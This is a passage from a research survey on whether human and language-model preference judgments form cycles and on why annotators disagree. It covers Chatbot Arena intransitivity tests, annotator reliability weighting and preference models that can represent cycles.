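A test for cycles needs comparisons that form loops. Finding a cycle in one person's preferences also requires that person to have judged every pair in the loop. Public votes on language models form many loops when pooled across people, but datasets in which one annotator judged every pair among three answers are hard to find.

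### What different datasets can show

Some ways of collecting preferences make cycles impossible. According to *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024), OpenAI's RLHF training data come from transitive rankings such as A over B over C. When an annotator ranks four answers, the ranking yields six pairwise preferences that can't contradict one another, even if the annotator was careless. Scores also prevent cycles, so each person's slider ratings in PRISM always form a ranking, possibly with ties.

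SHP-2 is a collection of comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange. According to *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has a higher score. Because the labels compare vote totals, they can't form a cycle even if the voters' preferences do.

| Data | What people did | Cycles a test could find |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rankings | Put several answers in order | None |
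| PRISM | Scored each answer on a slider | None |
| SHP-2 | Voted on forum comments | None |
| Memory study | Compared two answers per question | None |
| Chatbot Arena | Compared two models' answers to their own prompt | Cycles among models, in pooled votes |

Each vote on Chatbot Arena compares two answers to one conversation, but a cycle needs at least three. Individual users also vote too rarely to reveal much about their preferences among models. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. Researchers can still pool everyone's votes and look for cycles among models, but any cycle they find describes many people and prompts rather than one person's preferences.

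### Xing's test on Chatbot Arena

Xing used the Hodge decomposition from the previous section to measure the cyclic component in a release of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models.

1. **Select the votes.** Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 votes that named a winner. The largest connected network of these pairs contained 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. It has 43 independent loops.
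2. **Estimate the log-odds.** For each pair, Xing added half a win to both sides before calculating the win rate. This barely changes the result, but it keeps the log-odds finite if one model wins every vote.
3. **Measure the cyclic share.** Xing squared the cyclic component of each pair's log-odds, added up the squares with more weight on pairs with more votes, and divided by the same sum for the full log-odds. The result was 4.2%.
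4. **Simulate chance.** Xing fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the votes, then used them to generate random votes for the same pairs, with the same number of votes per pair. One score per model is exactly right for these artificial votes, so any cyclic component in them is sampling noise.

In 2,000 simulations, the cyclic share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in one simulation in 20. About 16 simulations reached the observed 4.2%, which gives a p-value of 0.008. A standard likelihood-ratio test gave a similar p-value of 0.007. Its statistic was 70.6, compared with an average of about 43 expected from noise alone.

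The result depends somewhat on which votes the analysis includes:

| Analysis | p-value |
|---|---|
| At least 50 votes per pair | 0.046 |
| At least 100 votes per pair (main analysis) | 0.008 |
| At least 200 votes per pair | 0.008 |
| Ties as half a win for each side, same pairs as the main analysis | 0.06 |

When Xing counted ties as half wins and also included pairs with few comparisons, the result was no longer significant. Xing attributes this to ties diluting the signal, which is plausible because each tie pulls the win rate towards 50%. But dropping ties removes more votes from some pairs than from others, because voters declare ties more often for related models.

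Xing also analysed each kind of prompt separately. On coding prompts, the cyclic share was 8.1%, compared with 4.5% expected from noise (p = 0.088). On creative prompts it was 4.1%, compared with 2.9%, and on mathematical prompts there was no excess. Xing considers this order suggestive because, in the theory behind the test, cyclic components arise when some differences between answers are harder to notice than others, and code is hard to evaluate. But mathematical solutions also take effort to check, so the theory doesn't obviously predict the absence of an excess there. The subsets were too small to be conclusive.

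### How large is the misfit?

The misfit is statistically significant but small. Xing measured it in bits per comparison, meaning the extra information needed to encode each vote using the scores instead of the true win rates. The raw figure was 0.0034 bits, but much of this is sampling noise, since the statistic of 70.6 would have been about 43 even if the scores were right. Subtracting that noise leaves about 0.0013 bits.

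That corresponds to an error of about two percentage points in a typical win rate. If the scores predict that a model will win 60% of its votes against another, the real figure might be 58% or 62%. By the same measure, predicting each vote from the scores leaves about 0.9 bits of uncertainty, so correcting the misfit perfectly would reduce the prediction penalty by only about 0.15%. The flexible models that Bakshi and colleagues tried on Arena votes had to estimate this very small pattern from noisy data, which helps explain why they gained almost nothing.

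The test also doesn't show a majority cycle, since a cyclic component this small could easily coexist with a complete ranking of the 32 models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined the majority preference between each pair of selected models in another release of Arena votes. GPT-4 beat every other model, but the models did not form a complete order. On its own, that is weak evidence of a real cycle, because sampling noise makes the majorities among three equally good models circular one time in four, and models lower down a leaderboard are often close in strength.

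### Pooling can create the pattern

Xing points out that pooling votes from different people and prompts can itself produce a cyclic component. Suppose half of all prompts are about coding and half are about writing. On coding prompts, model A has a score of 4, B a score of 2 and C a score of 0. On writing prompts, the three are equally good:

| Prompts | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
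| Coding | 88% | 88% | 98% |
| Writing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All | 69% | 69% | 74% |

No voter has a circular preference, and a Bradley-Terry model with one score per language model fits each kind of prompt exactly. In the pooled votes, A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, which implies that A should beat C 83% of the time. A actually beats C 74% of the time, so the loop total is 0.55 instead of 0.

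Differences between people can have the same effect, or a stronger one, as in the headache example and a similar one in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Votes comparing related models may also contribute to the misfit in Arena's data.

The 4.2% also might not apply to a set of models chosen at random. Xing's analysis covers only 74 of the 496 possible pairs among the 32 models, and according to *Chatbot Arena*, the platform collects more votes on models of similar strength. When the true differences between models are small, the same misfit makes up a larger share of the total.

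Xing's result is therefore good evidence that no single set of scores fully describes the pooled votes. It gives no information about how many voters, if any, have circular preferences.

### Has anyone counted cycles within individual annotators?

No one appears to have published a count of cycles within individual annotators' comparisons of model outputs, so whether such cycles exceed the chance rate is untested. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) noted the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Researchers can instead test models of cyclic preference on artificial data. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, for example, constructs such data by judging each pair of answers on a different criterion.

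*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposed using transitivity to measure how consistent annotators of generated text are, as a cheaper alternative to asking them every question twice. The paper contains no data, but it makes two points that any future count of cycles would have to address.

The chance rate depends on the response options. Random choices are transitive 75% of the time if annotators must pick a winner, but only 48% of the time (13 of 27 possible patterns) if they can also declare a tie and choose each of the three verdicts equally often. The check also assumes that annotators apply a fixed criterion. An annotator who switches between grammar and fluency may produce a cycle without being unreliable. Amidei therefore considers the check less appropriate for broad criteria such as overall quality, which many preference labels record.

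The closest human figures come from judgments of search results. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2021) asked online workers which of two documents was more relevant to a query. They used 12 queries with 12 documents each and collected at least three judgments per pair. When workers had to pick a winner, the pooled judgments formed a cycle in 97 of 2,640 document triples (3.7%).

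The observed rate of circular triples is far below the 25% expected from coin tosses, but a better comparison is the rate expected from annotator error. The workers' agreement score implies that two workers chose the same document about 75% of the time. If all disagreement were random error at the same rate on every pair, each worker would err on about 15% of choices, and a majority vote of three workers would err on about 6%. About 5.5% of triples would then be circular. The study found fewer than that, so ordinary error is enough to explain its cycles.

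When workers could call two documents equivalent, only 75% of triples were transitive. Most violations involved ties, for example when A equalled B and B equalled C, but A beat C. Such a triple isn't circular, and it can arise when differences too small to notice add up, as with Tversky's gambles. Of the 566 triples without ties, 11 (about 2%) were circular.

These verdicts are still pooled. Hui and Berberich explain that a crowdworker rarely judges all three pairs of a triple, so transitivity in their data depends on agreement between people. For individuals, they cite a study by Carterette and colleagues in which six trained judges compared documents by relevance to a query. On average, 99% of triples were transitive, and no judge fell below 98%. An error rate of 1% could produce the remaining cycles. Relevance is a narrower question than which of two chatbot answers is better, so annotators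 of model outputs would probably produce more cycles, but these results don't show how many.

### Six answers, twenty students

One study of model outputs does come close. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 graduate students to compare answers to 50 questions. Each question had six answers, making 15 pairs. The answers came from six models of different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set. The students judged every pair in both display orders and could declare a tie.

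Feng and colleagues calculated two measures. Instability is the share of pairs that received different verdicts in the two display orders. The violation score is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for them all to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

| Set | Instability | Violation score | Changes needed for unstable pairs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.5% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
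| Hard | 33.2% | 6.5 | 5.0 |

They conclude that even qualified people struggle to keep their preferences consistent and transitive. But their design can't support this as a claim about individuals. They deliberately gave the two display orders of each pair to different students, so different verdicts may simply mean that two students disagreed.

The violation score is also mostly a second measure of the same disagreement. If two verdicts on one pair conflict, no ranking can match both, so at least one has to change. On the hard set, 33.2% of 15 pairs is 5.0 pairs, which accounts for at least 5.0 of the 6.5 changes. On the easy set, unstable pairs account for almost the entire score. The remaining 1.5 changes per question on the hard set do involve contradictions across pairs, but these can come from combining different students' rankings or from ties that don't add up. (The remainder isn't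 a complete count of such contradictions either, because an unstable pair can fit a ranking in either direction and so hide a cycle.)

Some students may have judged several pairs from the same question, so the original records could contain complete triples from one person. Collecting such triples on purpose would be slow. In a related timing study on the same material, people took an average of 10.4 minutes for each hard comparison. At that speed, judging all three pairs of one triple twice would take about an hour.

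### How often do language-model judges produce cycles?

Jahan and colleagues counted cycles in the choices of three language models, which don't suffer fatigue from comparing long answers. The models judged answers to questions that call for a detailed explanation. The rate of transitivity violations was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are older models, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

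The paper gives no human cycle rate for comparison, although its dataset contains 1.3 million human preference labels. A rate from the full dataset would mean little, because most of the labels come from SHP-2, where cycles are impossible.

It is also unclear how the model rates compare with chance. Jahan and colleagues set aside some triples as "not testable", such as those in which one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, and don't report how many they tested. If they counted only triples in which A beat B and B beat C, or the reverse, random choices would produce cycles in half of the tested triples, compared with a quarter of all triples. The rates over all triples would also be lower than the reported ones. If the answers were in random order, 4.7% would fall to about 1.6%, and 15.3% to about 5.7%.

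Feng and colleagues tested 13 models as judges, using the same two measures as for the students. Here one model judged both display orders, so the results do concern the consistency of a single judge. Three of the models show the range on the hard set:

| Judge | Instability | Violation score | Changes beyond those for unstable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 43.6% | 6.7 | 0.2 |
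| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 8.9 | 0.3 |
| Students (pooled) | 33.2% | 6.5 | 1.5 |

For every model, the last figure was below 0.9, so nearly all of the measured violations could come from models changing their verdict on a single pair when the answers were swapped, because of position bias or randomness. The students' higher remainder is what we would expect from pooling people with different rankings, but the study can't confirm that explanation.

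Feng and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to "situational preference", in which a model applies different criteria to different pairs of answers. To test this, they had models write one set of criteria per question and use it for every pair. Instability fell by 16.1% and the violation score by 11.0%. But changing criteria between pairs can't explain instability, which is measured by comparing two verdicts on the same pair. The larger fall in instability suggests that written criteria mainly made individual verdicts steadier.

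Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found non-transitivity in model judges' preferences on AlpacaEval, which compares each model with a fixed baseline. Whatever its cause, this non-transitivity can make the models' ranking depend on the choice of baseline. Comparisons with a single baseline can't reveal such cycles.

Researchers disagree about what causes the cycles. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* removed them from model judgments and got better results when selecting answers, ranking models and tuning them to follow instructions. The paper interprets this as a sign that most of the cycles were noise. But removing cycles could help with selecting answers and ranking models even if the judge's preferences really were circular, because both tasks require an order.

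*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests instead that a model may switch between several transitive rankings from one sample to the next, so that cycles appear only when a researcher combines the samples. A statistical model with several rankings predicted the choices better. If so, even a cycle from a single model judge can result from pooling, as with the adviser's choices.

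## When annotators disagree, is it error or a real difference?

When two students in Feng and colleagues' study judged the same pair of answers differently, one may have made a mistake, or they may have wanted different things from an answer. Most preference datasets can't show which, because each person judges each pair only once.

### Why one label per person can't tell

Suppose 60% of the labels favour answer A over answer B. Perhaps each person picks A 60% of the time, or perhaps 60% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. In both cases, two people chosen at random both pick A 36% of the time and both pick B 16% of the time, so they agree 52% of the time. Adding more annotators only gives a more exact estimate of the 60%.

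The difference appears when the same people judge the pair again:

| Population | Two people agree | One person agrees with their earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 52% | 52% |
| 60% of people pick A 80% of the time, and the rest pick it 30% of the time | 52% | 64% |
| 60% of people always pick A, and the rest always pick B | 52% | 100% |

The gap between the two columns measures how much people really differ. It equals twice the variance in each person's chance of picking A. That variance is 0 in the top row, 0.06 in the middle row and 0.24 in the bottom row.

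Few datasets show both how often annotators agree with themselves and how often they agree with one another. In the study of social-influence techniques described earlier, people agreed with themselves more than with one another, which suggests lasting differences between them.

### Why do annotators disagree about chatbot answers?

Developers commonly train reward models on the majority verdict, which treats all other labels as noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) challenged this practice using the individual labels behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the helpfulness of the answers in about 12,000 pairs on a scale from 1 to 5. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with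 high disagreement, but Zhang and colleagues put them back.

They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers, leaving out pairs that had only ties and slight preferences. This made 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs divided. They drew up a list of causes from 100 divided pairs in each dataset. Three of them then coded 50 more from each to check whether they applied the list in the same way, and their agreement was moderate.

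| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
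| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a single disagreement can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotation errors.

The coding is weak evidence for that conclusion because the list has no category for an annotator's slip. "Errors" covers mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts. If someone clicked the wrong side on a pair whose answers differed in length, the coders could easily have recorded a disagreement about length. The amount of disagreement doesn't rule out slips either. If all four annotators preferred the same answer but each clicked the wrong one 12% of the time, 40% of pairs would have a split vote. The most persuasive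 cases are the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs in which different annotators significantly preferred opposite answers, since close calls are unlikely to explain those.

The study's results on reward models don't depend on the cause of the disagreement. One model trained on HelpSteer2 scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they were divided, and 0.86 when most declared a tie. A small gap was therefore a poor sign of a divided pair. Across the single-score models that Zhang and colleagues trained, the size of the gap scored only 0.44 to 0.49 at identifying strongly divided pairs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

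They then trained models to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. These models identified divided pairs better, scoring up to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. The best version on MultiPref predicted which answer people preferred as accurately as the single-score models did. A language-model judge had the same problem as the single-score models, picking a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators and 73% of the pairs they agreed on.

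### Near-chance agreement among seven readers

Later studies have looked for patterns in how each annotator disagrees. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories written by language models. One story in each pair came from a reasoning model, which had been trained to work through problems before answering, and the other from a model without that training. Two readers preferred the same story 51.9% of the time, almost exactly the rate in the 60/40 example.

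The seven readers had different leanings. One preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in 36.7%. If they had all shared the average leaning of 55%, nearly all of their individual rates would have fallen between about 42% and 68%. A leaning like this can be detected without repeating questions because it affects many different pairs, but it doesn't show whether a reader would make the same choice on a particular pair again.

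The study also argues that the readers were not choosing at random, because their overall preferences matched their verdicts on qualities such as empathy and engagement. For six of the seven readers, the best-matching quality agreed with the overall verdict at 0.47 to 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance. This argument is less convincing, because readers gave all six verdicts on a pair together. A reader who picked a favourite at random and then preferred it on every quality would look perfectly consistent.

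In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that language models had chosen to go with sentences. Differences in how generously the annotators scored accounted for 29.1% of the variation in their ratings, their different reactions to particular sentences for 22.9%, the difficulty of the sentences for 7.3%, and residual noise for 32.6%.

These figures can't be applied directly to preference labels. An annotator who is strict overall, or strict about every emoji for a particular sentence, marks down both models' emojis, so the strictness doesn't affect which model's they prefer. A preference for one model's emojis on one sentence would mostly end up in the residual, where the study's formula doesn't separate it from chance. Individual annotators still mattered, because Claude 3 Haiku ranked anywhere from first to last depending on which of the three the researchers left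 out.

### Estimating error rates and true labels together

Statisticians have a standard way to weigh annotators by reliability. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes how Dawid and Skene developed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from conflicting records. Their method assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes, and that annotators' answers are independent of one another once that label is fixed. It works in a loop:

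1. Take the majority verdict on each pair as a first guess at the true label.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates by comparing their labels with the current guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible true label, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first chooses A, and the other two choose B. If A is better, these labels have a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, A now has an 80% chance of being better, even though it lost the vote. Weighting annotators by their accuracy is a clear improvement on counting votes when there is a true answer.

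The method wrongly counts a minority's preferences as errors. Suppose five annotators judge 100 pairs and never make a mistake. They all agree on 60 pairs, but on the other 40, three prefer the shorter answer and two prefer the longer one. The method takes the majority's choices as the truth and gives the two dissenters an error rate of 40%. Someone who chose wrongly at random 40% of the time would get the same rate, but would repeat only 52% of their choices when judging the pairs again, while the two dissenters would repeat all of theirs.

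Even without repeats, the overlap between the dissenters' "errors" in this example is a warning sign. If the errors were independent, both dissenters would be wrong on about 16 pairs. They are both wrong on 40, which violates the independence assumption. A developer who checks only the error rates will miss the overlap.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found a similar problem when it applied the method to safety ratings. Annotators appeared to recognise unsafe content 78–83% of the time but safe content only 50–61%, which is close to guessing. The paper argues that annotators legitimately disagreed about what counts as safe, and that the method treated this disagreement as incompetence.

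*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tested several such methods on artificial data with known true views. Of 150 simulated annotators, 80% belonged to a majority group and 20% to a minority. Each of 500 items got five labels, and some labels were random. As the groups disagreed on more items, the standard methods kept finding the majority's view but increasingly missed the minority's. This is unsurprising, since with five labels drawn at random the minority would outnumber the majority on only about 6% of items.

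Their own model estimates a separate true label for each group, so annotators lose credibility only when they depart from their own group. It recovered both groups' views, although less accurately for the minority, and its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for the most similar standard method. But the simulation assigned everyone in a group the same view, and the model was given each annotator's group membership. Real groups are less uniform, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, warns that group identity doesn't always predict how an individual will label.

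### What reliability weighting gained in training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's idea to language-model training. The method estimates the true verdict on each pair of answers, which can be a win for either answer or a tie. It drops the estimated ties and trains on the remaining pairs using direct preference optimization or a related method, giving a pair more weight when reliable annotators agree on it.

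Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that each comparison has a latent true preference that reflects a real difference in quality. They say they don't mean to impose a single objectively correct answer, and they describe the estimate as a way of combining diverse labels. In practice, a consistent minority still gets a low reliability score.

On MultiPref, the method raised a Llama 3 model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, from 43.7% to 46.6%. A Qwen2.5 model's win rate on the same benchmark fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gains came with the SimPO training method, including one from 73.1% to 80.1% on another benchmark.

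Two other results help explain the gain for Llama 3. Simply removing the labels in which annotators had the least confidence raised the win rate to 45.2%, about half of the improvement. The estimated share of ties also rose from 12% to 29%, so the new method trained on fewer doubtful pairs. Some of those pairs may have been close calls, but others may have divided people with firm and opposite preferences.

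The benchmarks can't show whether the method served a minority worse, because they use language models as judges. Zhang and colleagues found that such a judge can pick a winner as readily when people are divided as when they agree. The HelpSteer2 results are even less informative about individual annotators. That dataset has no annotator identifiers, so Huang and colleagues treated all the labels in the same list position as the work of one person.

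### Treating stable differences as signal

The opposite approach is to keep the disagreement. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. But a dataset can contain both plausible differences and mistakes.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) tried to separate error from real difference by asking annotators to check their own work. Four people judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. Later they reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. Agreement started at 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Removing the labels that annotators rejected when reviewing their own work raised it to 0.50, and removing those that the other annotators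 rejected raised it to 0.69.

The rise to 0.50 is good evidence that some of the differences were mistakes, because people were applying their own standards. The rise to 0.69 is harder to interpret, because discarding labels that other people reject will increase agreement even if those labels express a sincere minority view.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to test a general model of labelling. The model separates item difficulty, lasting differences between annotators, momentary lapses, and differences in how people interpret a particular item. Only repeated judgments can separate the last two. The two rounds of judgments were about two months apart, so a change of mind would also look like a lapse.

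They conclude that the annotators' individual standards describe the data better than a single truth does, which goes further than their own test allows. Under that test, individual truths should make the variation between authors, and between particular author-reviewer pairs, much larger than the variation between items. These were 0.02 and 0.23, compared with 0.94 for items. The variation between reviewers was large (1.16), but a reviewer who rejects more labels may just be stricter. With four people, only the estimate for items can be precise. Chew and colleagues themselves describe the test as evidence towards real differences, not proof, since two people may agree because they share a bad shortcut.

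Annotators' explanations differ more clearly. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell which of the four annotators had written an explanation. Given one explanation and its label, it was right 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Accuracy rose to 96% when it used the average of 50 from the same person, because averaging cancels out the subject matter and leaves the person's habits.

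This shows that annotators have stable habits, but many of them are writing habits. One person wrote longer explanations, and another used more words such as "may" and "could". A simple analysis of writing style alone identified the annotator 50% of the time. Someone can have a recognisable style and still reverse half of their verdicts. The annotators' labels are more relevant, and these also differed. One annotator chose "neither" most often, and another chose "contradiction" most often. Neither result involves preferences between chatbot answers. The equivalent test for those would be whether the same people make the same choices again.

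### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week, or the instructions the annotator received.

Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of labels favour the answer that leaves the grant out. A Bradley-Terry model puts the two answers 1.39 points apart (the logarithm of 80/20). It would give the same gap if every student slightly preferred that answer and chose the other one by chance 20% of the time, so without income data, the low-income students' preferences look like noise.

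The labels also omit how much each group cares. Suppose the grant information is worth 10 points to a low-income student and −1 point to a high-income student. Including it is then worth 1.2 points on average, but it loses the vote four to one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when context is hidden, no method can always recover the order of these averages from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

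One method is to train a model that predicts a mean and a spread for each answer's score. An answer that some people love and others hate gets a wide spread, which pulls its predicted win rates towards 50%, even against much better or much worse answers. The spreads are then used to calculate how much of the variation in scores the answers account for. This share was 0.89 for a dataset of helpfulness labels, 0.77 for a dataset of harmlessness labels, and only 0.53 when the two were mixed without marking which was which.

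The drop shows that the method can detect a hidden difference, at least a large one. But the cause can't be determined from a low share, because hidden context is defined to include an annotator's random errors. The share also depends heavily on the form of the model. Another version gave 0.63 for the helpfulness labels alone. When Zhang and colleagues used the original training method to find pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, it scored only 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is chance.

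### One word, several meanings

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators who interpret the instructions differently may judge by different objectives that no one records. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean kind. They could then disagree about which answer is more helpful even if they agree completely about which is more informative and which is kinder.

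*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem, in which annotators understand the principles in the same way but rank them differently. For example, a chatbot user who feels tired and can't concentrate asks for advice. The answer should be accurate, refer the user to experts and avoid causing anxiety. An annotator who puts reassurance first may choose an answer that another rejects as inaccurate. The paper calls annotators' freedom to decide which answer is better "alignment discretion", and compares it to the discretion of judges. Courts develop their interpretations case by case, which leaves time for review and correction. By contrast, a preference label doesn't include the annotator's reasons, and a model can repeat the annotator's interpretation in millions of conversations.

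Repeating questions would show that two annotators really differ, but not whether they interpret the criterion differently or have different priorities, because each annotator can apply their own interpretation or priorities consistently.

The test for differential item functioning described earlier can at least show where the difference appears. Suppose two groups of annotators both reject answers with obvious errors 90% of the time. When one answer is more informative and the other is kinder, 80% of one group choose the informative answer, but only 30% of the other do. General carelessness can't explain a gap that appears on only one kind of pair.

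Factor analysis shows which judgments vary together. If ratings of "helpful" rise and fall with ratings of "informative" in one group and with ratings of "kind" in another, the two groups are using "helpful" to mean different qualities. The study of short stories contains a small version of this analysis. Engagement and authenticity counted for relatively more in two readers' overall preferences, while two others gave weight to many qualities.

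These patterns don't prove that people read the word differently, because annotators who agree on its meaning but value kindness differently would produce them too. To tell these explanations apart, a developer could interview the annotators, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, or define "helpful" as "informative" and ask again. If the gap disappears, the annotators can apply the same definition, but some may still want a kinder answer when they use the chatbot themselves.

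## What goes wrong in training when the cause is misread?

A developer who can't tell why labels conflict still has to train on them, and every training method assumes some cause for the conflict. The standard reward model treats any labels its scores can't reproduce as noise, while newer models can treat the same labels as real preference cycles.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

One answer can be much better than another even when only 55% of labels favour it. Suppose one of two answers about headaches recommends a painkiller that is dangerous for some patients, and few annotators notice. The labels may then only slightly favour the other answer, and the two could be mistaken for about equally good.

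Xing covers both cases with a model of limited attention:

log-odds that i beats j = d + a × (v_i − v_j)

Here v is the value an annotator would give an answer after taking in everything relevant. The attention a, which is nonnegative, is how much the difference in value affects the choice. The default tendency d is any pull towards one answer for reasons other than its value, such as its position or format. Both a and d can differ from pair to pair. If a is the same for every pair and d is zero, this is the Bradley-Terry model with rescaled scores.

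| Pair | Difference in value | Attention | Log-odds | Better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Hidden difference | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Same difference, careful reading | 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% |

A Bradley-Terry model gives the first two pairs the same small gap in scores, so training does little to steer the model away from the dangerous painkiller. For either pair, it takes about 270 labels for the majority to favour the better answer 95% of the time, whereas three are enough if annotators read carefully. Xing proves that when attention is low, the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of attention, so halving attention roughly quadruples that number.

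### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

The earlier example in which the wrong answer ranked first comes from this model. The true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and there are no default tendencies:

| Pair | Difference in value | Attention | Log-odds | Actual win rate | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
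| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

Every majority is correct, but the best-fitting scores rank B (1.11) above A (0.98), with C at 0. A's true lead over C is twice B's, but annotators mostly miss it.

More labels make the mistake more likely. B would score higher than A in about 75% of datasets with 100 labels per pair, and in about 99% with 1,000.

Nobody knows how often this happens in real preference data. The example works only if attention differs tenfold between pairs. In the closest measurement Xing reports, 25 people judged which of two bars was nearer to a target angle, and their sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold. But this variation is between people, and much of it would average out if a random mix of annotators judged every pair.

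### Why labels alone can't settle it

Xing proves that labels can't separate value, attention and default tendency. For any values v and any attention a, the model fits the data perfectly if the default tendency is set to the observed log-odds minus a × (v_i − v_j).

For example, the true values could be reversed, so that A is worth 0, B 1 and C 2, with attention set to 1 for every pair. Default tendencies of 1.4 for A over B, 2.4 for A over C, and 3 for B over C then produce exactly the win rates in the table. On this account, C is the best answer, and people choose A or B over it out of habit.

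Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of the total log-odds more precise, and every explanation that adds up to the same total stays equally likely. Using a larger reward model doesn't help distinguish these explanations either.

If default tendencies are zero, the better answer wins the majority in every pair that gets any attention. Direct comparisons then reveal the order of the answers, and only the sizes of the differences remain unknown. Limited attention therefore can't produce a majority cycle unless default tendencies are nonzero.

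Developers can balance out the effect of an answer's position by randomising the order, but annotators' preference for a familiar format is harder to remove. If the format adds the same bonus to an answer in every comparison and annotators' attention is constant, the bonus becomes part of the answer's score. The data then pass every test of fit, and the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers in that format.

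### A model that can represent cycles

The opposite mistake is to read noise as structure. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that can represent circular preferences. In its simplest form, each answer gets two numbers, x and y, instead of a single score:

log-odds that i beats j = x_i × y_j − y_i × x_j

If y is 1 for every answer, the log-odds reduce to x_i − x_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If the answers are points on a circle of radius 1, the log-odds equal the sine of the angle from i to j. When the short, thorough and warm answers are 120 degrees apart, each beats the next 70% of the time (log-odds of 0.87).

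With enough numbers per answer, the formula can reproduce any pattern of log-odds, including one produced by annotator errors. In practice, a language model computes the numbers from the text, which limits how many of these errors it can memorise. But nothing in the formula separates a preference cycle that would recur from one that wouldn't.

To test the model, Zhang and colleagues built circular preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers with AI ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three answers where, for instance, A beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty or another criterion. They then removed the criteria and kept only the winner of each comparison.

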